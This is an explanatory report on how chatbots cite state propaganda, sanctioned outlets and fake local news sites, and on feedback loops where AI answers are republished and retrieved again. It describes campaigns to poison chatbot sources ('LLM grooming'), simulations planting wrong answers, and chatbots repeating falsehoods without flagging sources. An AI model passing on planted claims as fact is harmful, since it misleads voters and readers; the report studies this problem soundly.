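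In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods and sells reliability ratings for news sites, asked ten chatbots about 15 false claims that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the network's narratives in 33% of their answers, according to Meduza (2025). At least some of the questions assumed the false claim was true, such as "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" (The Daily Declaration, 2025). Zelensky had not banned it.

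### Grooming or data voids?

In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) offered data voids as another explanation for such answers. They reasoned that chatbots should cite the network on many kinds of question, including those about famous claims, if grooming works, but only on obscure claims that no reputable outlet has covered if data voids are the cause.

The team asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 yes-or-no questions in April 2025. They asked each chatbot every question four times from Manchester and four times from Bern, which gave 416 answers. Three questions covered well-known claims, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine. Five came from NewsGuard's audit, and five covered details found only in Pravda stories, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia.

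The chatbots cited the network in 14 of the 160 answers to NewsGuard's questions, 20 of the 160 about obscure details, and none of the 96 about famous claims. This is the pattern expected from data voids, although only three questions covered famous claims. The results also differed by product. Copilot gave 28 of the 34 answers that cited the network, while ChatGPT and Gemini gave none.

Only 21 answers, or 5%, supported a false claim. Gemini gave about 14 of those without ever citing a Pravda site. Its errors could have come from other web pages, guesswork or its training data, and the grooming theory is partly about propaganda in training data. Counting citations can therefore show that the network rarely reaches answers through search, but it can't rule out an effect through training.

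The two explanations also overlap. An operator who republishes millions of articles on every subject will fill some data voids without trying to. Alyukov and colleagues reply that a network trying to exploit voids would concentrate on niche topics, whereas Pravda translates pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered it. This is a reasonable argument about the operators' intentions, but a person who asks about the Armenian laboratories may get the same bad source either way. Lawfare treats both explanations as real, with some falsehoods entering AI answers through data voids and others through deliberate attempts to corrupt the answers.

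### The Latvian election

*LLM grooming, measured* (2026), the largest test so far, fits neither explanation well. Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies of NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence collected 18,263 answers about Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election from Claude, Gemini, OpenAI's search and Google's AI Overviews. Sources that hostile states owned or influenced appeared in 34.6% of the Russian-language answers, 9.8% of the English ones and 4.0% of the Latvian ones.

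The Pravda network supplied only 1% of these hostile citations. Most of the rest led to openly Russian state media and institutions. The share of answers with hostile sources also didn't rise before the vote, which the team takes as a sign that the assistants' ordinary choice of sources mattered more than a coordinated campaign. The lack of a rise is weaker evidence than the network's 1% share, because a network that publishes heavily all year might not increase its output before an election.

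Language seems to matter more than data voids, which don't easily explain why hostile sources appeared most often on well-documented topics. In a comparison on the 2026 Swedish election, 20.9% of the Russian-language answers cited hostile sources, so the problem isn't confined to Latvia. If most independent reporting on a topic is in Latvian or Swedish, an assistant that searches in Russian may find mainly state media. The topic would then be well documented overall but close to a data void in Russian.

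A government that tightly controls its country's media may not need to plant sources to steer chatbots. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a study in Nature in which models answered more positively about China's government and leaders when asked in Chinese than in English. The researchers found the same pattern in other countries with little media freedom.

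An answer can cite a hostile source and still be accurate. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found that the answers they studied were generally factual, and a Russian ministry can be the right source for what Russia's government has said. But the assistants rarely told readers that a source belonged to a state or was close to one, so voters had little reason to treat it with more care.

### Tests built around obscure claims

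The Global Disinformation Index (GDI), a nonprofit that rates websites for disinformation risk, studied only data voids in *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026). GDI chose claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets barely mention, then collected 128 answers each from Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large. Claude repeated the claims in 70% of its answers and Mistral in 71%.

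When Claude repeated a claim, it flagged or contradicted it in 60% of answers and presented it as true in 28%. For Mistral, the figures were 20% and 48%. One question was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which GDI says it had not. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and said it could find no independent confirmation. Mistral's eight answers ranged from finding no evidence of a capture to stating it as fact.

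GDI's test shows how models can behave when they find little except propaganda. It doesn't show that the lack of other sources caused the errors, because the test included no questions on well-covered topics for comparison. A working paper by Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, provides some support for that link. According to NPR, Wack found that AI tools gave inaccurate information more often when questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones scarce.

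The British think tank Demos studied one outlet, the Foundation to Battle Injustice, which poses as a human rights organisation. Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary group, founded it, and the US and the EU have both sanctioned it. Nilsson-Julien (2026) explains in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* that the researchers took 50 narratives from ten of its articles and asked five models about them in English, French and German. One narrative was that Ukraine was using dead soldiers in meat products.

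Of about 3,000 answers, 16.6% endorsed the outlet's claims, repeated them uncritically or treated them as a legitimate part of the debate. Another 30.9% discussed the topic without revealing that the source was under sanctions, and 52% rejected or debunked the claims in some way. The models included GPT-4.1 Mini. OpenAI says it offered that model only to developers, not in ChatGPT, and has since retired it, so the results may be a poor guide to what ordinary users see now.

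The Demos report *AI Manipulation* (Miller, 2026) describes signs that the operators wanted machines to find their work. The models cited the outlet's material through 437 links on a group of sites that reinforced each other, which made one source look like many. Of the pages Miller's team examined, 98% let AI crawlers extract unlimited text, but this is weaker evidence because many ordinary websites allow it too.

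The press freedom group Reporters Without Borders tested whether chatbots would supply articles from RT and Sputnik, two Russian state outlets that the EU has blocked. According to The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026), ChatGPT, Claude and Grok produced summaries, links and word-for-word excerpts when asked. Gemini and Mistral's Vibe complied after repeated requests, and only Meta AI refused. The results are evidence about how well the sanctions work, but they don't show that chatbots offer state propaganda to people who haven't asked for it.

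### Fake institutes

Some operations try to look like a respectable source instead of flooding the web with articles. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes accounts, very likely run from Russia, that used ChatGPT to write social media posts promoting the International Burke Institute. The institute's website claimed Noam Chomsky and Francis Fukuyama among its experts. OpenAI checked 36 articles linked to the institute's experts and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere, some credited to the wrong people. The site also published a "sovereignty index" that favoured Russia and marked down Western countries.

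Real scholarship on the site could make the index look more credible to readers, and perhaps help it rank higher in a search engine that scores pages partly by their site. But OpenAI doesn't report that any chatbot cited the institute or that the operators were trying to make that happen. The operators' social media posts typically had few views, although their Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

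Russia isn't the only government involved in such work. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* summarises Guardian reporting on an Israeli-funded effort to prime chatbots with pro-Israel arguments. A website for a supposed American think tank published about a hundred reports, totalling more than half a million words, in nine days. The researcher Nick Cleveland-Stout found that the site was built by an advertising firm, which the Israeli government had paid nearly a million dollars through subcontracts. The payment and the pace of publication suggest a serious attempt, but they don't show whether any chatbot's answers changed.

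### Partisan sites in the US midterms

American political groups have an easier task because voters ask chatbots about local candidates who get little press coverage. Two NewsGuard researchers audited how seven chatbots answered questions about the midterm elections and published the results in Politico magazine in September 2026. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), 48.2% of the 168 answers cited at least one partisan site that looks like a local newspaper. Only one answer identified a cited site as partisan.

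Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026) quotes the researchers' claim that voters were unknowingly getting "partisan talking points in the guise of neutral news summaries". The citation count supports a narrower claim, because a chatbot could take a candidate's age or voting record from a partisan site and still write a neutral summary. NewsGuard also benefits commercially when chatbots seem to need its ratings.

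*Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026) reports that NPR asked ChatGPT which House candidates in Michigan's 4th district cared about affordability. ChatGPT listed the Democrat Sean McCann first for having the "most detailed published affordability plan" and cited the Kalamazoo Beacon. The Beacon looks like a local newspaper, but it had published only 16 stories, all about McCann.

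It is one of ten such sites, each promoting one Democrat in a close race, within a larger group of 37. ChatGPT cited at least one of the ten in 19 answers, about half of those NPR collected, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026). Nobody knows who runs them, and the Democrats' House campaign committee denied involvement. Google's products avoided promoting the sites, so even when a race gets little coverage, a chatbot's answer depends on how the company behind it chooses sources.

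The Beacon could influence ChatGPT's answer without publishing anything false. McCann may well have had the most detailed plan, but ChatGPT would have been less likely to find a rival with an equally good plan but no friendly newspaper. A fact-check of the answer would miss this kind of influence.

AI answers also included outright falsehoods during the campaign. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, Jessica Brandt describes a Russia-linked fake video that accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, of misconduct. The video appeared the day after early voting began, and AI tools from Google and Microsoft repeated its false claims.

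### Why the audits give such different rates

The published rates range from 5% to about 70%, mostly because the researchers asked different questions and counted different things.

| Audit | Subject of the questions | What counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | False claims spread by the Pravda network | Repeating the network's narratives | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | Kremlin claims, famous and obscure | Supporting the claim | 5% |
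| Alyukov and colleagues | The same claims | Citing the Pravda network | 8% |
| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues | Latvian election, asked in Russian | Citing a hostile-state source | 34.6% |
| GDI | Claims with little or no mainstream coverage | Repeating the claim, even with a warning | about 70% |
| Demos, July 2026 | Claims from one sanctioned outlet | Endorsing the claim or treating it as legitimate | 16.6% |
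| NewsGuard, September 2026 | US midterm elections | Citing a partisan site that looks like local news | 48.2% |

An audit's result can depend mostly on the subject it tests. GDI picked claims that appear almost only on Kremlin-aligned sites, so a chatbot that searched for them was bound to find those sites. The Latvian study asked about an election, and much of the coverage of it came from other sites. None of these audits used a random sample of real user questions, so their rates don't estimate how often an ordinary user sees propaganda. When NPR and NewsGuard tested chatbots on foreign falsehoods in July 2026, Google objected that such queries are rare, and the objection applies to most of the other audits too.

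The wording of a question also affects the answer. Asking "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?" instead of "Did Ukraine bomb the monastery?" invites a chatbot to explain something that never happened. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, asked four chatbots about the war in Ukraine in five Western European languages. Almost a fifth of the answers cited sources attributed to the Russian state, and questions biased in Russia's favour were more likely to produce such citations. An audit with more leading questions will therefore tend to report a higher rate for the same chatbot.

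Audits also differ on whether they count an answer that mentions a claim in order to reject it. In GDI's figures, Claude mentioned the claim in 70% of its answers but presented it as true in only about 20% (28% of 70%). For Mistral, the figures were 71% and about 34%. Alyukov and colleagues criticised NewsGuard's 33% figure for mixing answers that repeated a falsehood with answers that flagged it as disinformation. They also pointed out that NewsGuard hadn't published its full list of questions or its scoring rules.

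Some answers are hard to score under any rule. NPR asked Meta AI whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed illegally in France after medical treatment. The chatbot attributed the claim to the French magazine Le Point, which had never published it, and didn't say until the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation. NPR didn't count this as a debunking, but a more lenient auditor might have given Meta AI credit for the warning.

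### Citing, repeating and persuading

Planted sources can steer voters through a chatbot only if the chatbot finds them, their content changes the answer, and the answer changes what someone believes or does. These audits give strong evidence that chatbots cite state and partisan sources. They also show chatbots repeating false claims as true, though mostly in answer to questions that researchers chose because a falsehood was circulating.

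A chatbot may repeat a planted page's claim without having been influenced by the page, so researchers would have to compare answers with and without it. GDI came closest to this when it gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude. Those sites had appeared in the results for 30 of 34 answers, but with the list they appeared for only one. Claude still agreed with the claim about equally often in both conditions (10 and 13 of the 34 answers). The sample was too small to detect a modest effect, but the result suggests that a claim can still reach an answer through other pages when its best-known publishers are excluded.

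Chatbots can also be compared with ordinary search, which people would probably use if they had no chatbot. NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots 30 questions about falsehoods from Russia, China and Iran, and ran the same questions through four search engines. The chatbots debunked the claims about three-quarters of the time. They left claims completely unchallenged less often than the search engines did, even though a search engine passed if a single relevant link on its first page didn't repeat the falsehood uncritically. The AI summaries above search results did worse than the links. For the most part, AI answers cited state media about as often as the search engines linked to it, so much of this exposure seems to come from web search itself.

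There is little evidence about real users. Espreso's *AI chatbots quietly driving hundreds of thousands of users to Kremlin propaganda* (2026) reports an estimate that chatbots sent at least 300,000 visits to eight Kremlin-linked sites in the last three months of 2025. Some of those visitors may have asked a chatbot for RT or Sputnik by name, as Reporters Without Borders did. The visits also don't show whether people believed what they read.

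None of these audits measured whether the answers persuaded anyone, because the researchers asked the questions themselves and scored the chatbots' answers. An experiment could show one group of undecided voters in Michigan's 4th district ChatGPT's answer with the Kalamazoo Beacon among its sources, show another group the answer without it, and then ask both groups what they think of McCann.

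## What happens when AI answers are published and then retrieved again?

A chatbot's answers can become its own sources without anyone planning it. Suppose someone asks which grass seed to buy for a shady lawn. The system retrieves ten pages that recommend eight varieties between them, and the model names five. The owner of a gardening site asks the same question, has a model expand the answer into an article, and publishes it. A search engine crawls and indexes the article. When someone next asks about shady lawns, the retriever is likely to pick it because it began as an answer to the same question. The article replaces one of the original ten pages, so the model gets its own five choices back as source material and has less chance of seeing the three it left out. If someone publishes the new answer as an article too, the process can repeat.

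Chatbots don't normally publish their answers, so a person or an automated publishing system has to put them online before they can be retrieved again. Outsiders can rarely trace one answer from a chatbot to a web page and back into another AI answer on the live web, and most of the evidence comes from simulations.

### Ten rounds of factual questions

In *Spiral of Silence*, Chen, He and colleagues (2024) ran an early simulation with 800 factual questions, 200 from each of four standard sets. Five models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, each wrote a 100-word answer to every question from memory, and the team added these answers to a corpus of human-written text. In each later round, the models read the top five results for each question and wrote new answers, which also went into the corpus. The team ran ten rounds with several retrievers and rerankers.

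The first machine-written documents mostly made retrieval better. With BM25, the share of trivia questions with a correct answer somewhere in the top five results rose from 62.5% to 82%. Retrieval then got worse, and between the first round and the tenth this measure fell by an average of 21% on Natural Questions and 19% on PopQA, another of the four question sets. Yet the models' answers stayed about as accurate as before.

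Correct documents disappeared mainly from the results for questions that the models got wrong. In the early rounds, the top five results for these questions often still included a document with the right answer. By the tenth round they almost never did, while the results for questions that the models got right almost always did. Losing the correct documents didn't lower the models' scores, because they were already getting those questions wrong, but it removed evidence that a reader or a better model could have used to correct the wrong answers. In the later rounds, the models' answers switched between right and wrong on fewer than 1% of questions.

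Human-written text fell below 10% of the top 50 results in all four sets. Much of that drop came from the number of machine-written documents added. The team added five per question in each round, so by the tenth round each question had 50, enough to fill all the places. The first round is better evidence about ranking, because each question had only five machine-written documents. They took between 20% and 88% of the top five places, depending on the retriever and the questions. This doesn't show that retrievers rank text higher because a machine wrote it, since the models wrote those documents to answer the exact questions in the test.

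AI-generated text continued to displace human-written text even when the models improved. In a separate run with BM25, Chen and colleagues introduced more capable models in later rounds. Accuracy on Natural Questions rose from 29.5% to 33.7%, but the share of human-written text in the top five results fell from 78% to 6%.

The loop also did little to correct falsehoods. When the team replaced the first machine-written documents with ones supporting a chosen wrong answer, that answer appeared more often than the right one in two of the four sets. Correct answers became slightly more common over the ten rounds, but the planted wrong answers persisted.

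Two filters slowed the loss of human text but didn't stop it. An AI-text detector kept the human share of the top five results above 30% on Natural Questions, but it removed useful human pages, and accuracy on the trivia questions fell by more than 14%. A filter that removed near-duplicates maintained or improved accuracy but preserved much less human text.

### RAG Collapse

In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) tested newer models on questions with no single correct answer. Most were comparisons, such as "Who are the best Twitch streamers currently?", and the rest were requests for general advice. Both authors work at Graphite, a marketing agency that sells services to help clients appear in AI answers. They have published their raw data, so other researchers can check the results.

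For each question, the experiment began with the pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews had cited. A model wrote ten answers from those pages, then expanded one or more of the answers into online articles without changing their content. The model then answered the question ten more times with the new articles among its sources. These articles are self-authored pages, meaning pages generated from a model's own earlier answer and later retrieved by the same model.

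The three simulations differed in how the articles reached the model:

- In Replace All, self-authored pages replaced every source in each of ten rounds.
- In Replace One, a self-authored page replaced one original source per round, for 20 rounds.
- In Search, one self-authored page joined a pool in each of up to 30 rounds. The original pages stayed in the pool, and a retriever chose the ten most relevant chunks.

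Druck and Smith counted a comparison question as collapsed when all ten answers named exactly the same things. They counted a general question as collapsed when GPT-5.2 judged every pair of answers it checked to be paraphrases of each other. By these definitions, 1,216 of the 1,528 runs (79.6%) ended in collapse. The runs covered 1,019 different questions.

| Simulation | Model | Comparison questions collapsed, start → end | General questions collapsed, start → end |
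|---|---|---|---|
| Replace All | GPT-5.2 Chat | 3% → 88% | 30% → 91% |
| Replace One | GPT-5.2 Chat | 3% → 88% | 21% → 95% |
| Replace One | Gemini 3 Pro | 3% → 80% | 7% → 69% |
| Replace One | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2% → 92% | 11% → 98% |
| Search | GPT-5.2 Chat | 2% → 77% | 32% → 75% |
| Search | GPT-5.2 | 7% → 74% | 8% → 83% |

About 8% of all runs met the definition of collapse before any self-authored page appeared, so the loop accounts for somewhat less than 79.6%. In a control test without self-authored pages, answers varied as usual and didn't collapse.

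Replacing just one of the original sources with a self-authored page raised the share of comparison questions that had collapsed from 3% to 23%. Replacing all the sources at once with self-authored pages raised it to 29%, only slightly higher.

Which names survived depended a lot on chance. Druck and Smith ran the Twitch question nine times, and different streamers survived each time. Names that only a few of the first answers mentioned usually disappeared, but even names in all ten dropped out about 7% to 10% of the time. Half-Life, for example, was in every first-round answer about the best video games of all time but was gone by round ten. Questions were somewhat less likely to collapse when their first answers were longer and named more things.

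### Does a model prefer its own pages?

Druck and Smith looked for the reason in the Replace One simulation, where one self-authored page competed with the original sources. Self-authored pages had a citation rate of 38.9%. Among the original pages, the rate was 9.4% for those a detector classed as machine-written and 7.4% for the human-written ones, so machine authorship alone made little difference.

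Self-authored pages were cited more often even when the researchers accounted for measured differences in quality. They had GPT-5.2 score every page from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including accuracy, thoroughness and how directly it answered the question. Self-authored pages scored higher on most of them. Among pages with full marks for relevance, organisation and directness, the citation rate was 38.2% for the 75 self-authored pages and 13.3% for the 118 originals, a ratio of 2.9 to 1. In a regression that adjusted for all eight scores, the estimated effect of self-authorship was 26 percentage points.

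Druck and Smith think the results suggest that models favour their own work, but say they can't tell whether the writing style or the content is the cause. Content seems more likely, because a page the model wrote collects in one place the points it had already picked from all the other sources, so the next answer can cite that page for almost everything. None of the eight scores measures this. Style also seems less likely because Żatuchin found that models barely favour their own text over other machine-written text.

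If a different model wrote the extra page from the same sources and the answering model cited it just as often, self-preference couldn't explain the result. Druck and Smith suggest a similar test for future work.

### Three models sharing one database

Different models can also converge. In *LLM Web Dynamics*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2025) connected three small models, from Meta, DeepSeek and Mistral, to a shared database of 20 posts about cryptocurrencies. Seven were positive, seven neutral and six negative. In each of 60 rounds, every model read a random half of the database, wrote one sentence about Bitcoin's prospects, and added it to the database.

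In an early round, the Meta model predicted a stable price of around $30,000, while the other two wrote about regulation, new digital currencies and adoption by large companies. By round 60, all three wrote nearly the same sentence about mainstream adoption, institutional integration, a growing user base, regulation, volatility and security. The measured distance between their average answers had fallen from about 20 to about 5.

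The models read posts at random, so this convergence didn't depend on a retriever that favours machine-written text. But the experiment's design may have caused some of it, because the models read ten posts at the start and about 100 by the end. Larger random samples resemble each other more closely, whoever wrote the posts. The experiment also used only one question. Wang and colleagues don't treat convergence as good or bad in itself, since its value depends on what people want from the answers.

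### Why fresh sources matter

A small mathematical model, offered here only as an illustration, shows how copying can produce agreement without anyone preferring one answer to another. Suppose there are N pages on a topic, each giving one answer, and N new pages replace them in every round. A fraction m of the new pages are fresh, meaning that someone did independent work and reached an answer that no other page gives. Each of the rest copies a random page from the previous round. If S is the chance that two pages agree, then:

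new S = (1 − m)² × [1/N + (1 − 1/N) × S]

Two pages can agree only if neither is fresh, which has probability (1 − m)². In that case, they agree if they copied the same page, which has probability 1/N, or two different pages that already agreed.

With ten pages and no fresh ones, S rises from 0 to 0.10 after one round, 0.65 after ten and 0.88 after twenty, and eventually reaches 1. If one page in ten is fresh, S settles at about 0.30, the solution to S = 0.81 × (0.1 + 0.9S).

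| Fresh share of new pages (m) | Long-run S with 10 pages | Long-run S with 100 pages |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 1% | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| 5% | 0.48 | 0.08 |
| 10% | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| 20% | 0.15 | 0.02 |

The number of fresh pages matters more than their share. One fresh page per round gives an S of about 0.3 whether there are ten pages or 100. In AI search, though, N is closer to the number of pages that answers draw on than to the number that exist. A hundred good pages about shady lawns add little variety if every answer draws on the same ten.

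Fresh pages are less useful when copies are more likely to be chosen as sources. S would settle near 0.48 instead of 0.30 if each copy were three times as likely as a fresh page to become a source for the next round, which is roughly the gap that Druck and Smith found between pages of similar quality.

In *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, Riis (2026) analyses the same kind of chance loss in text. If a word makes up a fraction p of the existing text, the chance that it is missing from a new batch of M words is (1 − p)^M, so rare words are the most likely to vanish. By the same formula, when ten new pages copy at random, an answer found on one page in ten has a 35% chance of disappearing in a single round, compared with 0.1% for an answer found on half the pages. A lost answer can't come back without fresh text.

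Riis also shows that text keeps more of its structure if publishers select for correctness, quality or novelty than if they publish whatever a model generates. The proofs use very simple models that predict each word from the few before it, and Riis doesn't claim that modern language models follow the same equations.

### What the simulations leave out

In this model's terms, all three simulations set m to zero, meaning that nobody published a new review, test or correction while the loop was running. Druck and Smith left out other new content because it would have added many more settings to choose. Their results therefore show how quickly answers converge in the extreme case where an AI model's own articles are the only new pages. On the live web, a newly opened restaurant or a gardener's seed trial can add information that no AI model has written about.

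As in the poisoning experiments, the articles entered the collection without having to get past spam filters. The simulated publishers also kept writing about exactly the same question. Some commercial topics may come close to this, because many sites publish their own version of the same "best of" list, but most topics probably don't.

Collapse in *RAG Collapse* means that the answers lost variety, not that they became wrong, so the 79.6% can't be used as an error rate. Ten lists of the best video games may differ mainly because models pick their words partly at random, and a fixed list can be as good as a varied one. Druck and Smith left out factual questions because a good system should answer those the same way every time.

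The loss of variety can still matter, even though a person who asks once sees only one list either way. When the lists vary, different people hear about different restaurants. After a collapse, everyone gets the same names, possibly chosen by chance, and a restaurant that drops out loses the customers it got from these lists, even if it is as good as the ones that stayed.

For factual questions, the best evidence still comes from Chen and colleagues. The older models they tested stayed about as accurate over ten rounds of feeding answers back. Accuracy also held roughly steady in the NAVER experiment, but that experiment didn't feed answers back.

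### The parallel with model collapse

Researchers have studied a similar loop in training for longer than the one in retrieval. Models trained on earlier models' output can degrade, which is called model collapse. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that collapse happens in a simplified statistical case when each model learns only from the previous one's output, and finds that keeping even 1% real data changes the outcome qualitatively. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes proofs and experiments in which adding machine-written text to the human originals, instead of replacing them, limited the drift. *Position* (2026), a paper about communities with little training data, argues that catastrophic collapse often results from unrealistic experiments that discard the old data.

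Keeping real data doesn't remove every problem. *Context Collapse* also cites a theoretical result in which as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. *Position* warns that machine-written text can easily overwhelm a small body of real text, such as the writing available in a minority language. But *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) found that the right mixture of synthetic and natural text helped substantially in a single large training run. These results suggest that developers can avoid severe model collapse if they keep enough real data and choose the synthetic data carefully.

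The same remedy is weaker in retrieval. A training run can use every document the developer keeps, but a search system passes only a few to the model. In the Search simulation, about three-quarters of the runs ended in collapse even though all the original pages stayed in the pool. *SynthSentry* (2026) points out that remedies for model collapse assume that someone controls the loop, knows which model produced the text, or has labels for the data. A company training a model may meet one of these conditions, but nobody controls everything published on the web.

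### Loops on the live web

The clearest real cases come from search marketing, where many sites use AI to cover news about Google. In one case, Perplexity told Ray about a September 2025 "Perspective" update that was invented. Months later, Ray found that chatbots still described the update and explained how it had supposedly changed search rankings. Pages describing it were still in the index, so a new article about it could use either those pages or the chatbots as a source.

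Jon Goodey, another search marketer, published a similar error as an experiment. According to Search Engine Journal's *SEO Test Shows It’s Trivial To Rank Misinformation On Google*, he was using AI to prepare a newsletter when he noticed that it had invented details of a Google update in March 2026, and he published them on LinkedIn. Search Engine Journal reports that his article reached the first page of Google's results for "Google March update 2026" and that AI Overviews presented the invented update as fact. Some independent marketers then repeated the story without checking it, but the industry's main publications ignored it.

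An AI answer can also add material that wasn't in its source. When Ray planted her own fake update in January 2026, AI Overviews linked her joke about leftover pizza to Google's real trouble with pizza-related searches in 2024. Anyone who copied that answer would have published a more convincing story than Ray's original.

People can put an AI answer back on the web by asking whether it is true. In January, a confused website owner posted on the forum WebmasterWorld that Google's AI was describing an "Authenticity Update" in detail, although Google's own list of updates didn't mention it. Ray, posting as lilyraynyc (2026), replied that there had been no update and that it was part of her experiment. A similar question with no reply would have left one more page about an update that never happened, without a correction.

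In these cases, AI answers repeated machine-written errors found through search, and the errors sometimes then appeared on new pages. The cases don't show a model retrieving its own earlier answer, because nobody knows which models wrote most of the pages. They also involve false claims on narrow subjects, whereas *RAG Collapse* measured the loss of variety in answers to popular questions.

The same loop could develop more slowly in scholarship. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) notes that audits have found references to nonexistent papers in published research. Those references stay in the record, where AI research tools can retrieve them, but it isn't yet clear how often later papers reuse them.

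Authorship is easier to establish for Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia written by Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. According to Search Engine Journal, it opened in October 2025 with about 885,000 articles that Grok had generated or rewritten, some copied from Wikipedia. One article said that the singer Feist's father had died in 2021 but cited a 2017 magazine article. Adair (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, nevertheless credits Grokipedia with finding details in obscure parts of the internet.

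Other companies' chatbots soon began to cite Grokipedia. Ammon News' *Latest ChatGPT model uses Elon Musk’s Grokipedia as source, tests reveal* describes a Guardian test in which GPT-5.2 cited Grokipedia nine times across more than a dozen questions, including some about Iranian institutions and a British historian. heise online's *ChatGPT uses Grokipedia* reports that Grokipedia's content has appeared in Claude's answers too.

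Larger counts suggest that AI answers rarely cite Grokipedia. techyes' *Ai chatbots citing grokipedia* gives figures from the marketing-data company Ahrefs that work out to citations in about one in 1,100 Gemini answers, one in 1,800 Copilot answers and one in 200,000 AI Overviews. Many of these citations seem to come from obscure or very specific questions, where there may be few other pages to cite. By October 2026, Ahrefs had counted 356,200 AI citations of Grokipedia and 24.9 million of Wikipedia, about 70 times as many, according to Everything-PR's *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026).

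When ChatGPT cites Grokipedia, one company's model is relying on another's. The loop is complete only if Grok then revises an article using pages that someone made from ChatGPT's answers. That could happen, since Musk has said he wants Grok to research whatever is publicly available. But Grokipedia barely changed for part of 2026. *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia Quietly Stopped Updating In April* (Masnick, 2026) relays Lawfare's finding that it stopped accepting updates in April, and SpaceX's page didn't mention the company's stock market listing in June. *Grok снова начал проверять статьи в ИИ-энциклопедии Илона Маска* (Монахова) reports that Grok has since begun reviewing articles again. During the pause, chatbots could still pick up Grokipedia's old errors, but few new ones could have entered it from the web.

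## Have AI answers become less reliable as the web has changed?

Audits repeated with the same method have so far shown no steady drop in the overall reliability of AI answers. NewsGuard found chatbots repeating more false claims in 2025 than in 2024, partly because they had stopped declining to answer. The BBC and the AI company Oumi both found fewer errors in their second rounds. But AI companies changed their models between rounds, so better models could have hidden any damage from a worse web.

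### False claims and refusals

NewsGuard, which has run the most rounds of testing, regularly asks ten or eleven chatbots about false claims circulating in the news. According to its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), the chatbots repeated false claims in response to 18% of questions in August 2024 and 35% in August 2025. Over the same year, the share of questions they didn't answer fell from 31% to zero.

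Some of the rise comes from chatbots answering more questions, since a chatbot that declines to answer can't repeat a falsehood. Among the questions they did answer, the false share rose from about 26% (18 out of 69) to 35%, which is far from double. The chatbots also rejected the false claim in 65% of cases, up from 51%. NewsGuard (2025) also reports a broader fail rate that counts refusals as failures, and this fell from 49% to 35% because the chatbots refused less often. Whether a refusal is better than a risky answer depends on where the person looks next.

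| Month | Repeated a false claim | Gave no answer | Rejected the claim | False share of answered questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% | 26% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% | 32% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% | 21% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% | 35% |

The June figures, from Talbot and Olson (2025) in *AI False Claims Monitor*, show how much the choice of month matters. If NewsGuard had compared August 2024 with July 2025, it would have found that the false share of answered questions fell from 26% to 21%. The rate then rose 15 points in one month, so fast that a change in the web as a whole is unlikely to be the cause.

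The news probably explains much of the variation. NewsGuard's *June 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) attributes that month's high rate to several breaking stories, including the war between Israel and Iran and the shooting of two Minnesota lawmakers. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) suggests that the rate then dropped because fewer stories were developing faster than fact-checkers could verify them.

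By January 2026 the rate was just over 28%, lower than in August 2025 and about the same as in June, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026). The test used only ten false claims, so if NewsGuard asked equally often about each, a single claim that fooled every chatbot would add ten percentage points to the rate. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — May 2026* (2026) covers the same 11 chatbots and again uses ten claims, but the public summary gives no overall rate.

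The results for Perplexity are the strongest hint in the series that sources got worse. In August 2024 it rejected every false claim, but a year later it repeated almost half of them, according to the technology news site The Decoder. Neither fewer refusals nor the addition of web search can explain the change, because Perplexity refused nothing in 2024 and was already a search engine. But the second test used different false claims, and Perplexity may have changed its models or how it chooses pages. In the August 2025 test, Claude repeated false claims 10% of the time and Gemini 17%, so a polluted web doesn't affect every product equally.

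### The BBC's two rounds

Journalists at the BBC graded answers about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, first in December 2024 and again in May and June 2025. The second round was part of a larger study with the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) compares the BBC's results from both rounds:

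| Significant problem with | First round (362 answers) | Second round (237 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Anything | 51% | 37% |
| Accuracy | 31% | 25% |
| Missing context | 22% | 13% |
| Telling opinion from fact | 12% | 3% |

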